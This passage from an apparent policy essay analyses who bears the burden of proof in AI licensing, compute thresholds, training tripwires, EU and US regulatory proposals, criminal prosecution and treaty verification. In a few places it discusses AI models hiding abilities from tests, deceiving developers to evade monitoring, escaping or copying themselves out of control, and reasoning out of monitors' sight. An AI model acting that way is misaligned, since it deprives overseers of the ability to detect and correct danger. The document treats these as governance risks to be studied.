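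A regulator could deal with this by licensing the run in stages. If a test halfway through still pointed to a score of 60, with the standard deviation down to 5 points, the chance of exceeding the limit would be about 0.1%. MIRI's draft already lets the technical body request partly trained models, so that body could run such tests. The method would work badly for an ability that appeared suddenly near the end of training.

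Once training is over, the applicant can replace its forecast with test results. These are better evidence, but by then the model exists and someone could steal it. The results also go out of date. MIRI warns in its commentary that a new way of prompting an old model could make it perform much better. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, points out that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. A model that passes its tests could later exceed the limit without further training, so a licence based on capability should require new tests when people find better ways to use the model.

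### How a fixed limit loosens over time

Compute limits weaken over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could do with 10^24 FLOP after two years what once took 9 × 10^24. After about four years and two months, a training run of 10^22 FLOP, which MIRI's draft would leave unrestricted, could produce a model as capable as one trained at the prohibition threshold when the treaty began.

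The speed of this progress is uncertain. Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, cites a factor of 2.5 for image recognition, which would lengthen the four years to five. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A 30% error in a company's estimate matters little by comparison.

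MIRI proposes restricting research that would make training more efficient, and lowering the thresholds if progress continues anyway. The technical body would test licensed models to find out what developers could now do with a given amount of compute. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

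The default therefore favours the old threshold. If the technical body had strong but incomplete evidence that 10^23 FLOP had become dangerous, and one of the two governments was unconvinced, developers could go back to applying for runs of up to 10^24. Either government's inspectors could still refuse any of these runs, but they could not refuse runs in the free tier below 10^22. The drafters could reverse the default by letting an emergency reduction stand until both governments agreed to undo it. They could also write a yearly reduction into the treaty, so that anyone who wanted to keep the threshold unchanged would have to show that algorithms had stopped improving.

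### Why a compliant model may not be safe

A developer that shows its run will take 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP has shown that the run is small, but the assumption that small runs are safe comes from the people who set the threshold. MIRI's commentary reports that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP had "so far appeared to be innocuous" and puts the prohibition below the level at which its authors expected danger, given 2025 algorithms. If they were wrong, a developer could meet every compute condition and still produce something dangerous. Any licensing regime has to plan for that possibility.

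What a model learns can matter more than its size. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on children's stories takes as much compute as training it on the same number of tokens from virology papers. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would see the data and could refuse the virology model, but the applicant would not have to prove anything about it. Aguirre would put an expert virology system in a stricter tier even if it could do nothing else.

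*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also lists pre-release safety evidence and controls on training as separate gaps in British regulation.

### Licences that also require evidence of safety

Aguirre and ControlAI have proposed licences that would require applicants to provide evidence about both compute and capability. Their compute thresholds are much higher than MIRI's, so their proposals rely more on the safety evidence.

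| Proposal | When the rules begin | What the applicant must show | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | Code, data, a compute estimate and the use of approved techniques | 10^24 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP for reporting; licences by capability | Compute used and, in the higher tiers, a safety case | 10^27 FLOP |
| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP for a training licence | A plan for reducing risks, including how to shut the system down | Set by prohibited capabilities |

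Aguirre's licensing requirements would become stricter as models became more capable. The developer of a weak system might only have to notify the regulator, while the developer of a very strong one would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety, security and control before starting work. A developer could avoid the strictest liability rules by showing that its system was small, weak, narrow or unable to act on its own. Aguirre thinks regulation would take years to set up, and wants the liability rules in place first.

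The most unusual part of the plan is a metered licence, enforced by security features in AI chips. Like a prepaid electricity meter, these would let a chip do only a certain amount of work before it needed a new permission. If each permission covered 10^21 FLOP, the 7-billion-parameter run would need 84 of them. The chips could also produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute used, so inspectors would no longer have to trust the developer's estimate.

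A project with a metered licence stops unless the regulator keeps renewing its permission, whereas one with an ordinary licence continues until the regulator finds a reason to stop it. A regulator that is unsure about a metered project can therefore stop it by waiting. Metering would be useful if a model began to behave strangely, but it could also switch off a hospital's diagnostic system because an official was on holiday or a government wanted to put pressure on its owner. Short permissions seem easier to justify for training, which can usually resume after a delay, than for services people depend on.

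ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets out three kinds of licence. Companies would need the first to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Data centres would need the second if they could perform more than 10^17 operations a second, about the capacity of 100 H100 chips. They would also have to track their hardware and check who their customers were. Businesses that build products on a licensed model would need the third, and would get it automatically if they did not significantly increase the model's capabilities.

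Some prohibitions would apply to models of any size. Developers could not build systems that surpassed human intelligence in general tasks, escaped their intended environment or improved other AI systems. They would also need a safety case showing that the AI would not use the capabilities of concern. A safety case is harder to provide than a compute estimate because it is a claim about how the model will behave.

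Automatic approval also depends on showing that an upgrade adds no significant capability, but ControlAI does not explain who would have to prove this. A business that connects a licensed model to new software may not know how much more capable it has made the system. If the business only had to declare the upgrade insignificant, the regulator would learn about mistakes after the product was in use, but if it had to test every product thoroughly, approval would hardly be automatic.

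None of the three proposals specifies how convincing the evidence must be. Aguirre's quantitative guarantees come closest, but the regulator would still have to choose the numbers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar gap in rules proposed by a leading AI developer, which largely left measurement methods and threshold definitions to the government.

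### Whether licensing would entrench large companies

Critics of licensing worry that it protects existing companies. Much of the cost of an application is the same for every applicant. At $2 an hour for each chip, the 7-billion-parameter run would cost about $94,000. If the lawyers, security and paperwork cost another $1 million, a university planning that run would probably give up. The same $1 million would add only 1% to the costs of a company that spends $100 million on training.

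Large companies may also influence the conditions. In August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly finished a "voluntary" framework for the most advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, described the result in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A new company cannot prepare evidence for conditions it has not seen, and a company that regularly deals with the government is more likely to learn them.

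MIRI's draft would also give an advantage to companies that had already trained models above 10^24 FLOP. They could keep running those models, but nobody could train a new competitor of the same size for as long as the treaty lasted.

Supporters of licensing reply that high thresholds exempt almost everyone. Aguirre expects only a few major companies to face requirements, and ControlAI's training licence would begin at a level that about 30 models had passed by 2025, by MIRI's count. Small companies could also build on the many large models that are free to download. Regulators can also make allowances. The European Commission has promised particular consideration to companies that were releasing their first model with systemic risk when its rules took effect.

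This reply works better for Aguirre's and ControlAI's thresholds than for MIRI's. A well-funded university laboratory with 16 H100 chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and would then need the approval of two governments. The exemption would also shrink if regulators lowered the thresholds to keep up with better algorithms. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP, cut by a factor of three each year, would fall below 10^23 after about four years and three months, and many more companies would then need a licence.

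Regulators could reduce the disadvantage by providing free software for estimating compute, running the capability tests at public expense and charging fees in proportion to the size of the run. A small laboratory could then afford to produce the evidence, though the applicant would still lose if it was inconclusive.

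## What a regulator must show to halt training under a tripwire

Once a developer has a licence, its work continues unless a tripwire halts it, and the regulator usually has to show that the tripwire's condition has been met.

Suppose a licensed training run is half finished when a test suggests the model could break into the computers that control a power grid. Stopping the run would take several steps, and the party that bears the burden of proof can change from one step to the next.

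| Step | Who has to show something | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers write the trigger | Nobody yet | Lawmakers choose the danger and the standard of proof |
| The regulator gathers evidence | The regulator | Grounds for demanding records or access to the model |
| The regulator makes a finding | The regulator, under most wordings | That the trigger condition has occurred |
| The halt takes effect | The regulator, if it needs a court order | That the law allows a halt, and sometimes that it is urgent |
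| The developer contests the halt | Whichever side has to go to court | That the finding was wrong, or that it was right |
| Work resumes or ends | The developer or the regulator, depending on the law | That the problem is fixed, or that the danger remains |

### Three ways to word the trigger

A trigger could apply when the regulator has shown danger, when it reasonably suspects danger, or when nobody can rule danger out. Statutes rarely attach numbers to these phrases, but suppose they mean a probability of danger above 50%, 10% and 1% respectively. In the earlier example of a test for dangerous systems, a system had a 2% chance of being dangerous before the test, about 25% if flagged and about 0.4% if it passed.

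| Trigger | Before any test | After the test flags the model | After the model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator has shown danger | Training continues | Training continues | Training continues |
| The regulator reasonably suspects danger | Training continues | Training halts | Training continues |
| Nobody can rule danger out | Training halts | Training halts | Training resumes |

If the regulator has to show danger, it can never stop a run on a single bad result from this test. It would need a second result or a much better test. A regulator that needs only a reasonable suspicion can act on a single bad result, although three out of four of the models it stopped would be safe.

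If the trigger is that nobody can rule danger out, the burden of proof returns to the developer. The regulator needs no evidence, and the run stays halted until the developer produces a result that rules danger out, which is close to requiring a second licence. Drafters can soften this rule by requiring a warning sign first, such as a large improvement over the previous model on a test of weapons knowledge. The sign would create a rebuttable presumption of danger. The regulator would have to prove the sign, and the developer would then have to show that the model was safe.

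Reasonable suspicion seems best suited to short halts. American police may briefly stop someone on a reasonable suspicion based on specific facts, but they need stronger grounds for an arrest. An AI regulator could similarly be allowed to pause a training run for two weeks on reasonable suspicion, but need stronger grounds to extend the pause. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a paused run can usually resume where it stopped.

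The choice of danger matters as much as the standard of proof. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) lists "critical safety incidents" that developers should report to a government agency within 15 days. They include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a loss of control that causes death or injury. If lawmakers used these incidents as triggers for a halt, a regulator could prove them fairly easily, but the harm would already have happened. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. This could trigger a halt earlier, but a regulator would have to show that the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and that it materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The reporting deadline could also be too slow for a tripwire, since 15 days is a sixth of a three-month training run.

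### How Anthropic applied a "cannot rule out" trigger to itself

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, although it had not established that the model needed them. The company's policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The third level, ASL-3, was meant to stop people from using a model to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop capable criminals from stealing its weights.

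Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy required ASL-3 safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had made that determination for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests, and Anthropic wrote in its full report on the decision that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. Under the policy, that uncertainty was enough to require the developer to apply the safeguards.

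The safeguards included programs that screened questions and answers for help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which would slow the theft of a file as large as the weights. Anthropic could remove or adjust the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

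However, Anthropic did not halt anything. It released the model, and if the safeguards were unnecessary, the harm was some extra computing and some legitimate questions blocked by mistake. A "cannot rule out" trigger is much easier to defend when its consequences are so small. If unnecessary safeguards do a hundredth as much harm as a wrongful halt, and safeguards work as well as a halt, the 1% threshold derived earlier from the harms of error falls to about 0.01%. The ASL-3 case is therefore a good precedent for precautionary safeguards, but a weak one for stopping a training run on the same evidence.

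Anthropic has since reorganised its policy. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, has main sections on a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and on risk reports with external review, while its notes on ASLs are in an appendix. In a risk report, the company has to argue that the overall risk is low, so reviewers consider more than whether a model has crossed a threshold. But the policy is a "voluntary framework", so the company still decides whether to stop.

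### Whether scaling policies presume safety

When the first tripwire policies appeared in 2023, Miotti objected that they reversed the normal burden of proof for dangerous industries. Miotti argued that they let development continue until auditors had clear evidence that a model already had dangerous capabilities, which could be too late when the risk was extinction.

Miotti had other complaints that did not depend on the burden of proof. The policies did not specify what a company had to do once it found that its model could build a biological weapon. They let a company break its commitments if the company itself judged that a competitor was creating an unacceptable risk. The tests also relied on complete lists of dangerous abilities and scenarios, which nobody had. People were regularly discovering new abilities in models that millions were already using.

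Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 partly addresses the complaint about the burden of proof, since the company acted without clear evidence of danger. It does less to address the other complaints, because Anthropic chose the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results itself, and applied the rule to safeguards at release, after the model had been trained.

Supporters of tripwires argue that they avoid stopping useful work on speculation. A company can keep training a model that helps chemists until there is a concrete sign that it also helps people carry out poisonings. Tripwires can also win support from people who disagree about the risk. People who put the chance of an AI takeover at 0.01% and at 90% could both agree to halt any model that copies itself out of its developer's computers, because the less worried group expects the rule never to apply. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*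 makes a related case for government powers, suggesting that policymakers start with a lighter approach and adapt it as models improve.

This defence depends on the warning coming early enough. If dangerous abilities develop gradually and tests can detect them, a tripwire may give regulators time to act. If an ability appears suddenly, or a model hides it, the tripwire could trigger too late for a halt to help. Nobody has shown that the most dangerous abilities will come with a reliable warning, so it seems unwise to rely on a tripwire alone to prevent irreversible harms.

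### The EU's graded powers

Articles 90 to 93 of the EU AI Act give the European Commission several powers over general-purpose models, each with different grounds for its use. The Commission acts mainly through its AI Office.

| Power | Who acts | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | A panel of independent scientists | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk |
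| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission | The information is necessary to assess whether the company is complying |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The AI Office | The information received is insufficient to assess compliance, or the office is investigating systemic risks |
| Demand for safeguards against a systemic risk (Article 93) | The Commission | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about the risk |
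| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate |

The early steps require little proof because they do little harm. An alert must describe the facts and reasons behind it, but the scientists need only a suspicion. The Commission can then ask for documents and, if it evaluates the model, request access to it, including its source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine. This lets the regulator build its case in stages without first having to prove a danger.

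The standard for demanding safeguards is higher. A "serious and substantiated concern" must be based on evidence from an evaluation, but the Commission presumably does not have to show that a catastrophe is more likely than not.

The Act sets no separate evidential test for its most drastic measures, restriction and recall. They only have to be necessary and appropriate, whereas a demand for safeguards requires a serious and substantiated concern. EU law also requires such measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect strong evidence before upholding a recall. But a company cannot tell from the Act how strong that evidence must be.

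The Act is also a poor fit for a tripwire on training. Restriction, withdrawal and recall concern a model's availability on the market, and Article 93 does not expressly allow the Commission to stop a training run. The Commission could argue that a pause in training is a safeguard against systemic risk, but a company could dispute this. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so settled practice has had little time to develop.

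### What American proposals would require

The United States has no general AI tripwire, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw public access altogether. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, noted that a security vulnerability had prompted the order and that people disagreed about how serious it was. Whether or not the decision was right, Bullock objected that the government had improvised with powers designed for other purposes and had given the company no due process.

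Anthropic's framework, published that month, offers lawmakers several options, one of which would prevent an agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The agency could act only if the required reports were missing, if the outside evaluator was unqualified, lacked independence, or had too little time or access, or if the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

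This would make the agency's case easier to prove, because it could cite an evaluator's report instead of establishing the danger on its own. But if the evaluator found no significant risk, the agency could not block the model on that ground, even if its own scientists strongly disagreed.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October 2026, set a harder test. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal judge in Washington,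 D.C.

"Imminent" may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. A half-trained model on a company's own computers could be likely to cause a disaster in a year, but not soon enough to count as imminent. Having to prove every condition also makes the government's case harder. If a judge thought that each of three independent conditions was 75% likely to be met, the chance that all three were met would be only 42%. The government could then lose if the judge considered the conditions together, even though it would win if the judge considered each one separately.

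The draft seems to have weakened the government's power to halt training. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that no department or agency other than Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Commerce's power covered only release and use, so on these accounts the draft gave nobody an express power to stop a training run, and removed any that other agencies might have had. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft arguably made it legally harder to block a dangerous model. The Fable 5 order supports that argument, but the government can use the power behind that order without giving the company a hearing, which makes it a poor model for a permanent law.

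Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrode state laws. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, also said that the draft left out some things the company wanted. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino said that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn newer ideas about slowing AI development into policy language.

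Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, developed those ideas in November and proposed that governments should be able to block risky training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the plan as an early outline of possible legislation. The plan had five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier of AI.

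A regulator needs a different kind of evidence to block training than to block release. Most of the grounds for blocking release in Anthropic's June framework would carry over easily, since an agency could refuse to let training start until the company had filed its risk assessment and given evaluators enough access. The remaining ground would not, because it concerns the danger of models "as deployed", and a model in training has not been deployed. The agency would have to rely on a forecast or on tests of a partly trained model, so it would often fail if it had to show that the finished model would be dangerous.

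The speed limit avoids much of this difficulty. Amodei suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. To enforce this, a regulator would only have to show that the new model was much stronger, which is far easier than showing it was dangerous. But safe models would have to wait too. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving future models.

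### Testing without a power to halt

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would give the government excellent evidence but set no tripwire. Developers of advanced AI would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, give it whatever it needed, which could include a model's code, training data and weights. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

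The department would try to break a model's safeguards with methods at least as strong as those it expected real attackers to use. It would then give the developer a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. It would also advise Congress on permanent rules, including options as drastic as nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Under the bill, a developer could legally release a model that failed every test, as long as the developer cooperated. In evidence law terms, the developer would have a burden of production but no burden of persuasion. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run, so the department might see a model early, but the bill gives the department no power to stop the run.

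Bullock found a similar gap in a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The government could punish a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records from one. The bill was less clear about what would happen if the auditor found the company's safeguards inadequate and the company ignored the advice.

Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill would let the government examine a model's weights but not act on what it found. Anthropic's leaked draft would let the government act, but the government would depend on reports from evaluators whom the developer could pay. These evaluators would not need a licence, and Bullock warned that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. A working tripwire would combine the Senate bill's access to weights with a standard for halting training that a regulator could realistically meet.

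### The regulator's handicap

A regulator that must show danger before it can halt training starts without most of the evidence. The developer has the training records, the test results and the logs of what the model did inside the company, and its staff know which results surprised them. The developer also has the most to lose from a halt. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put officials in a similar position, because they needed some evidence of risk before they could order the tests that would provide that evidence.

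Even with full access, tests can understate what a model can do. A tester may ask a question badly, or the model may recognise the test and hide its abilities. Suppose half of all dangerous models hid their abilities successfully, so that the test flagged only 40% of them instead of the 80% in the earlier example. The chance that a flagged model was dangerous would then fall from 25% to about 14%, and the chance that a model that passed was dangerous would rise from 0.4% to about 1.3%.

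With a weaker test, a regulator that had to show danger would be even further from proving it. A developer that had to show that the risk was below 1% would also fail, because passing the test would no longer be enough. Weaker tests therefore hurt whichever side has the burden of proof. Developers have a good reason to invest in better tests under a "cannot rule out" trigger, and a reason not to if the regulator has to show danger.

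The handicap could also grow. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of bad intentions. If future models did more of their reasoning without writing it out, monitors would have only the models' actions to judge. A tripwire based on what monitors notice could then become less sensitive as models became more capable, which is when missing a warning sign would matter most.

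Lawmakers can reduce the regulator's handicap without moving the whole burden to developers. Placing evaluators inside companies, as Amodei proposes, would let outsiders see problems during training instead of months later. A law could also treat missing evidence as a ground for action. Under Anthropic's June framework, an agency could seek to stop a company from releasing further models if the evaluator had too little access, without having to prove what the evaluator would have found. The same rule could apply to training. If a company deleted the logs of a run or refused to provide a copy of the model, the regulator could presume that the trigger condition had been met until the company showed otherwise.

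### Contesting a halt and starting again

A developer that thinks a halt is unjustified will want a quick decision. At $2 an hour per chip, 100,000 idle chips would cost about $4.8 million a day. A company can also lose its lead over competitors during a delay. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and Amodei called that "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

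The burden of proof can depend on which side has to go to court. If the regulator needs a judge's permission to halt a run, as in Anthropic's leaked draft, it will normally have to persuade the judge because it is the one asking for a change. If the regulator can order the halt itself, the developer has to challenge the order. American courts generally uphold an agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, which can be less evidence than a judge would need to reach the same finding independently. In a doubtful case, the same trigger could therefore lead to a halt under one procedure but not the other.

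Allowing such challenges helps guard against retaliation. In a separate dispute, the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, a federal judge in California ruled that the label did not rest on a credible threat and was retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government. A regulator that could halt training on suspicion alone, without effective review, could punish critics in the same way.

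Court proceedings can take months, and a dangerous training run might finish before they end. Under Anthropic's framework, the government could act at once to prevent an imminent catastrophe, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The regulator could therefore stop a run on limited evidence, but would have to support its decision soon afterwards. The period would have to be long enough for testers to study the saved model, because otherwise the regulator would often reach the deadline with the same evidence it had at the start.

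If a halt expires automatically, the regulator has to prove that the halt should continue. If it lasts until the developer has fixed the problem, the developer has to prove that the fix worked, and a short pause could become permanent if nobody knows how to do that. It seems fair to make the regulator justify the first weeks, when it may have acted on a suspicion. Once tests have confirmed a dangerous ability, the developer should have to show that it has removed the ability or made it safe, since the developer knows the most about what it changed.

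A run that never triggers a halt has not been shown to be safe, because the regulator may have looked in the wrong place or found evidence that fell just short of the standard. Amodei would therefore let people sue developers that fail to take reasonable care, even if those developers have complied with every regulation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). That would give a company a reason to stop a worrying run before the regulator could prove that it had to, at least for harms small enough to leave someone able to sue and a company able to pay.

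## Proving that a company or a state has broken the ban

Authorities that accuse a developer of breaking the ban normally have to prove it, whereas a developer that asks for permission has to persuade them. The same test result can therefore be enough to keep a model off the market but not enough to punish its developer. In the earlier example, a model that a test had flagged had about a 25% chance of being dangerous, which is more than enough to refuse a licence under a 1% threshold but far too little for a criminal conviction. William Blackstone, an 18th-century English judge, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Putting that ratio into the cost formula gives a threshold for conviction of 10 / (10 + 1), or about 91%.

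### What a US prosecutor would have to prove

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, people could "in some cases" go to prison for up to 20 years, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means a court would dissolve them.

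American prosecutors have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt every fact that makes up a crime. If they charged someone over a system with one of the bill's "precursor" traits, they would have to prove that the defendant developed, possessed, funded or deployed the system, that the system displayed the trait, and that the defendant had the required state of mind.

Payroll records, invoices and computer logs would usually prove what the defendant did, but the system's capabilities would be harder to prove. If a government expert spent three weeks adjusting prompts before a chatbot deceived anyone, the defence could argue that the expert had created the behaviour, or that the developer had updated the chatbot since the alleged crime. A charge of building superintelligence would be harder still to prove, because jurors would have to be sure that a system could do something nobody had seen it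 do.

Prosecutors would probably prefer to charge a developer with breaking the pause on advanced AI. They would then have to prove only that training took at least 10^25 operations, which they could do from chip and electricity records unless the run was close to that threshold.

Congress could not make the other charges easier to prove by copying the EU's presumption about large models. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the murder conviction because the jurors might have thought the defendant had to disprove intent. An instruction to presume that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations was superintelligent would probably fail for the same reason. Congress could instead make the unlicensed training a crime in itself, and let defendants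 escape conviction by proving, for instance, that their model only forecast the weather. The court has allowed laws that make defendants prove such a defence, as long as the prosecution still proves the crime.

### Recklessness and what the developer knew

The state of mind that the law requires could decide many cases. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found a rifle modified to fire automatically. Its owner said it had never fired automatically while he had it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew about the features that made it an illegal machine gun. By the same reasoning, if the law required knowledge, a hospital that downloaded a model without knowing it could deceive people would have a good defence.

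The bill's criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, according to Reason. In American criminal law, people are usually reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Suppose an internal test suggested that a model was deceptive, and a manager released the model without investigating. The manager might escape a charge that required knowledge by saying the test had seemed faulty. A charge of recklessness could still succeed, because the manager knew of the risk and ignored it.

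Company leaders have supplied some evidence of awareness. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation. They also quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But a general fear of AI doesn't establish that an executive knew a particular model might have a banned trait. Prosecutors would need more specific evidence, such as an email about that model's test results.

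Companies might commission fewer tests, or write less down, to avoid creating evidence of what they knew. US courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the defendant believed that a fact was probably true and took active steps to avoid confirming it. A court might not apply this rule to a company that simply never looked. Lawmakers could close this gap by making it an offence to skip a required test, which prosecutors could prove without showing what the test would have found.

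"Unjustifiable" would also require jurors to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. If a model with a 5% chance of having a banned trait was helping to design cancer drugs, two juries could reasonably disagree about whether the benefit justified the risk.

Sanders and Casar's summary also covers anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the rules. A prosecutor could charge an attempt before a superintelligence was finished, which matters if a finished one might be beyond anyone's control. The prosecutor would normally have to prove that the defendant intended to build one and took a substantial step towards doing so. Recklessness is generally not enough. Scher and colleagues note that many AI companies openly aim to surpass people at all cognitive tasks, so much of the evidence of intent would already be on some defendants' own websites.

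### How vague definitions affect a criminal case

Vague wording helps a regulator that is deciding whether to grant a licence, because the applicant has to show that its system falls outside the definition. In a criminal trial, vague wording helps the defendant, because judges may read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour and can strike down a law that gives people no fair warning of what is illegal.

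In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down part of a federal law as too vague. The provision imposed longer sentences on people with previous convictions for crimes that carried "a serious potential risk of physical injury", so judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and guess how risky it was. Deciding whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence would take similar guesswork. However, the court did not object to laws that ask jurors to judge the risk of what a defendant actually did. A prosecutor could also avoid the general phrase by relying on one of the six listed traits.

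Some of the listed traits also contain vague words, such as "greatly", so jurors might agree on every measurement and still acquit. If Congress authorised it to, the new department could reduce this problem by publishing a test and a pass mark for each trait. Prosecutors would then have to prove the system's score. But developers could design a dangerous system to score just below the mark.

Mistakes about intent are especially harmful when the penalty is dissolving a company. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded documents about Enron, a client that had collapsed. The firm, which had about 28,000 employees in the United States, soon fell apart. Almost nothing was left of it by 2005, when the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the jury instructions had let jurors convict without finding that the firm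 knew it was doing wrong.

A court could avoid repeating this by waiting for the last appeal before it dissolved an AI company. But the company's models might be too dangerous to leave running that long, so the government would need a separate power to stop them on weaker evidence. The sponsors' summary suggests such a power, since the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but it gives no standard of proof for ordering the destruction.

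### How voting rules decide who has to persuade whom

US prison sentences would not stop laboratories in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause. Roll Call reported that the US bill would require the new department to seek international agreements to ban superintelligence. Those agreements would need a way to prove that a state had broken them.

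Arms control treaties often let a council of governments decide whether a state has broken the rules. Members may vote for political reasons, so a vote is not the same as a finding of fact. But the voting rule determines which side loses when too few members are convinced, much as the burden of persuasion does in court.

| Decision | Votes needed | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention | 31 of 41 to stop it | The inspection goes ahead |
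| Start of an on-site inspection under the nuclear test ban treaty | 30 of 51 to approve it | No inspection takes place |
| Continuation of that inspection after the first progress report | 26 of 51 to stop it | The inspection continues |
| Sanctions relief under the Iran deal, after a complaint | 9 of 15, with no veto, to keep it | The sanctions return |

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a challenge inspection of another. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority of all its members, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The accuser must give its reasons but does not have to persuade the council.

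The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, first puts the burden on the accuser. Under Article IV, the council has 96 hours to decide on a request for an inspection, and at least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days. The burden then moves to the accused state, because the inspection continues unless a majority of the council votes to end it.

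Suppose 28 members of the test ban council favour an inspection and 23 oppose it. The 28 could not start the inspection, but they could keep it going if it had already started. If the council used the chemical weapons rule, opponents would need 39 votes to stop the inspection, 16 more than they have.

The stricter rule for nuclear tests makes some sense because a wrongful inspection would burden the accused state more. A test ban inspection can cover 1,000 square kilometres and last up to 130 days, while a chemical challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Although chemical challenge inspections are easier to start, no country asked for one in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that accuses another and finds nothing may damage its own reputation, whatever the voting rule.

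### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which included a procedure known as "snapback". Any country in the deal could notify the council of what it believed was significant non-performance. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief.

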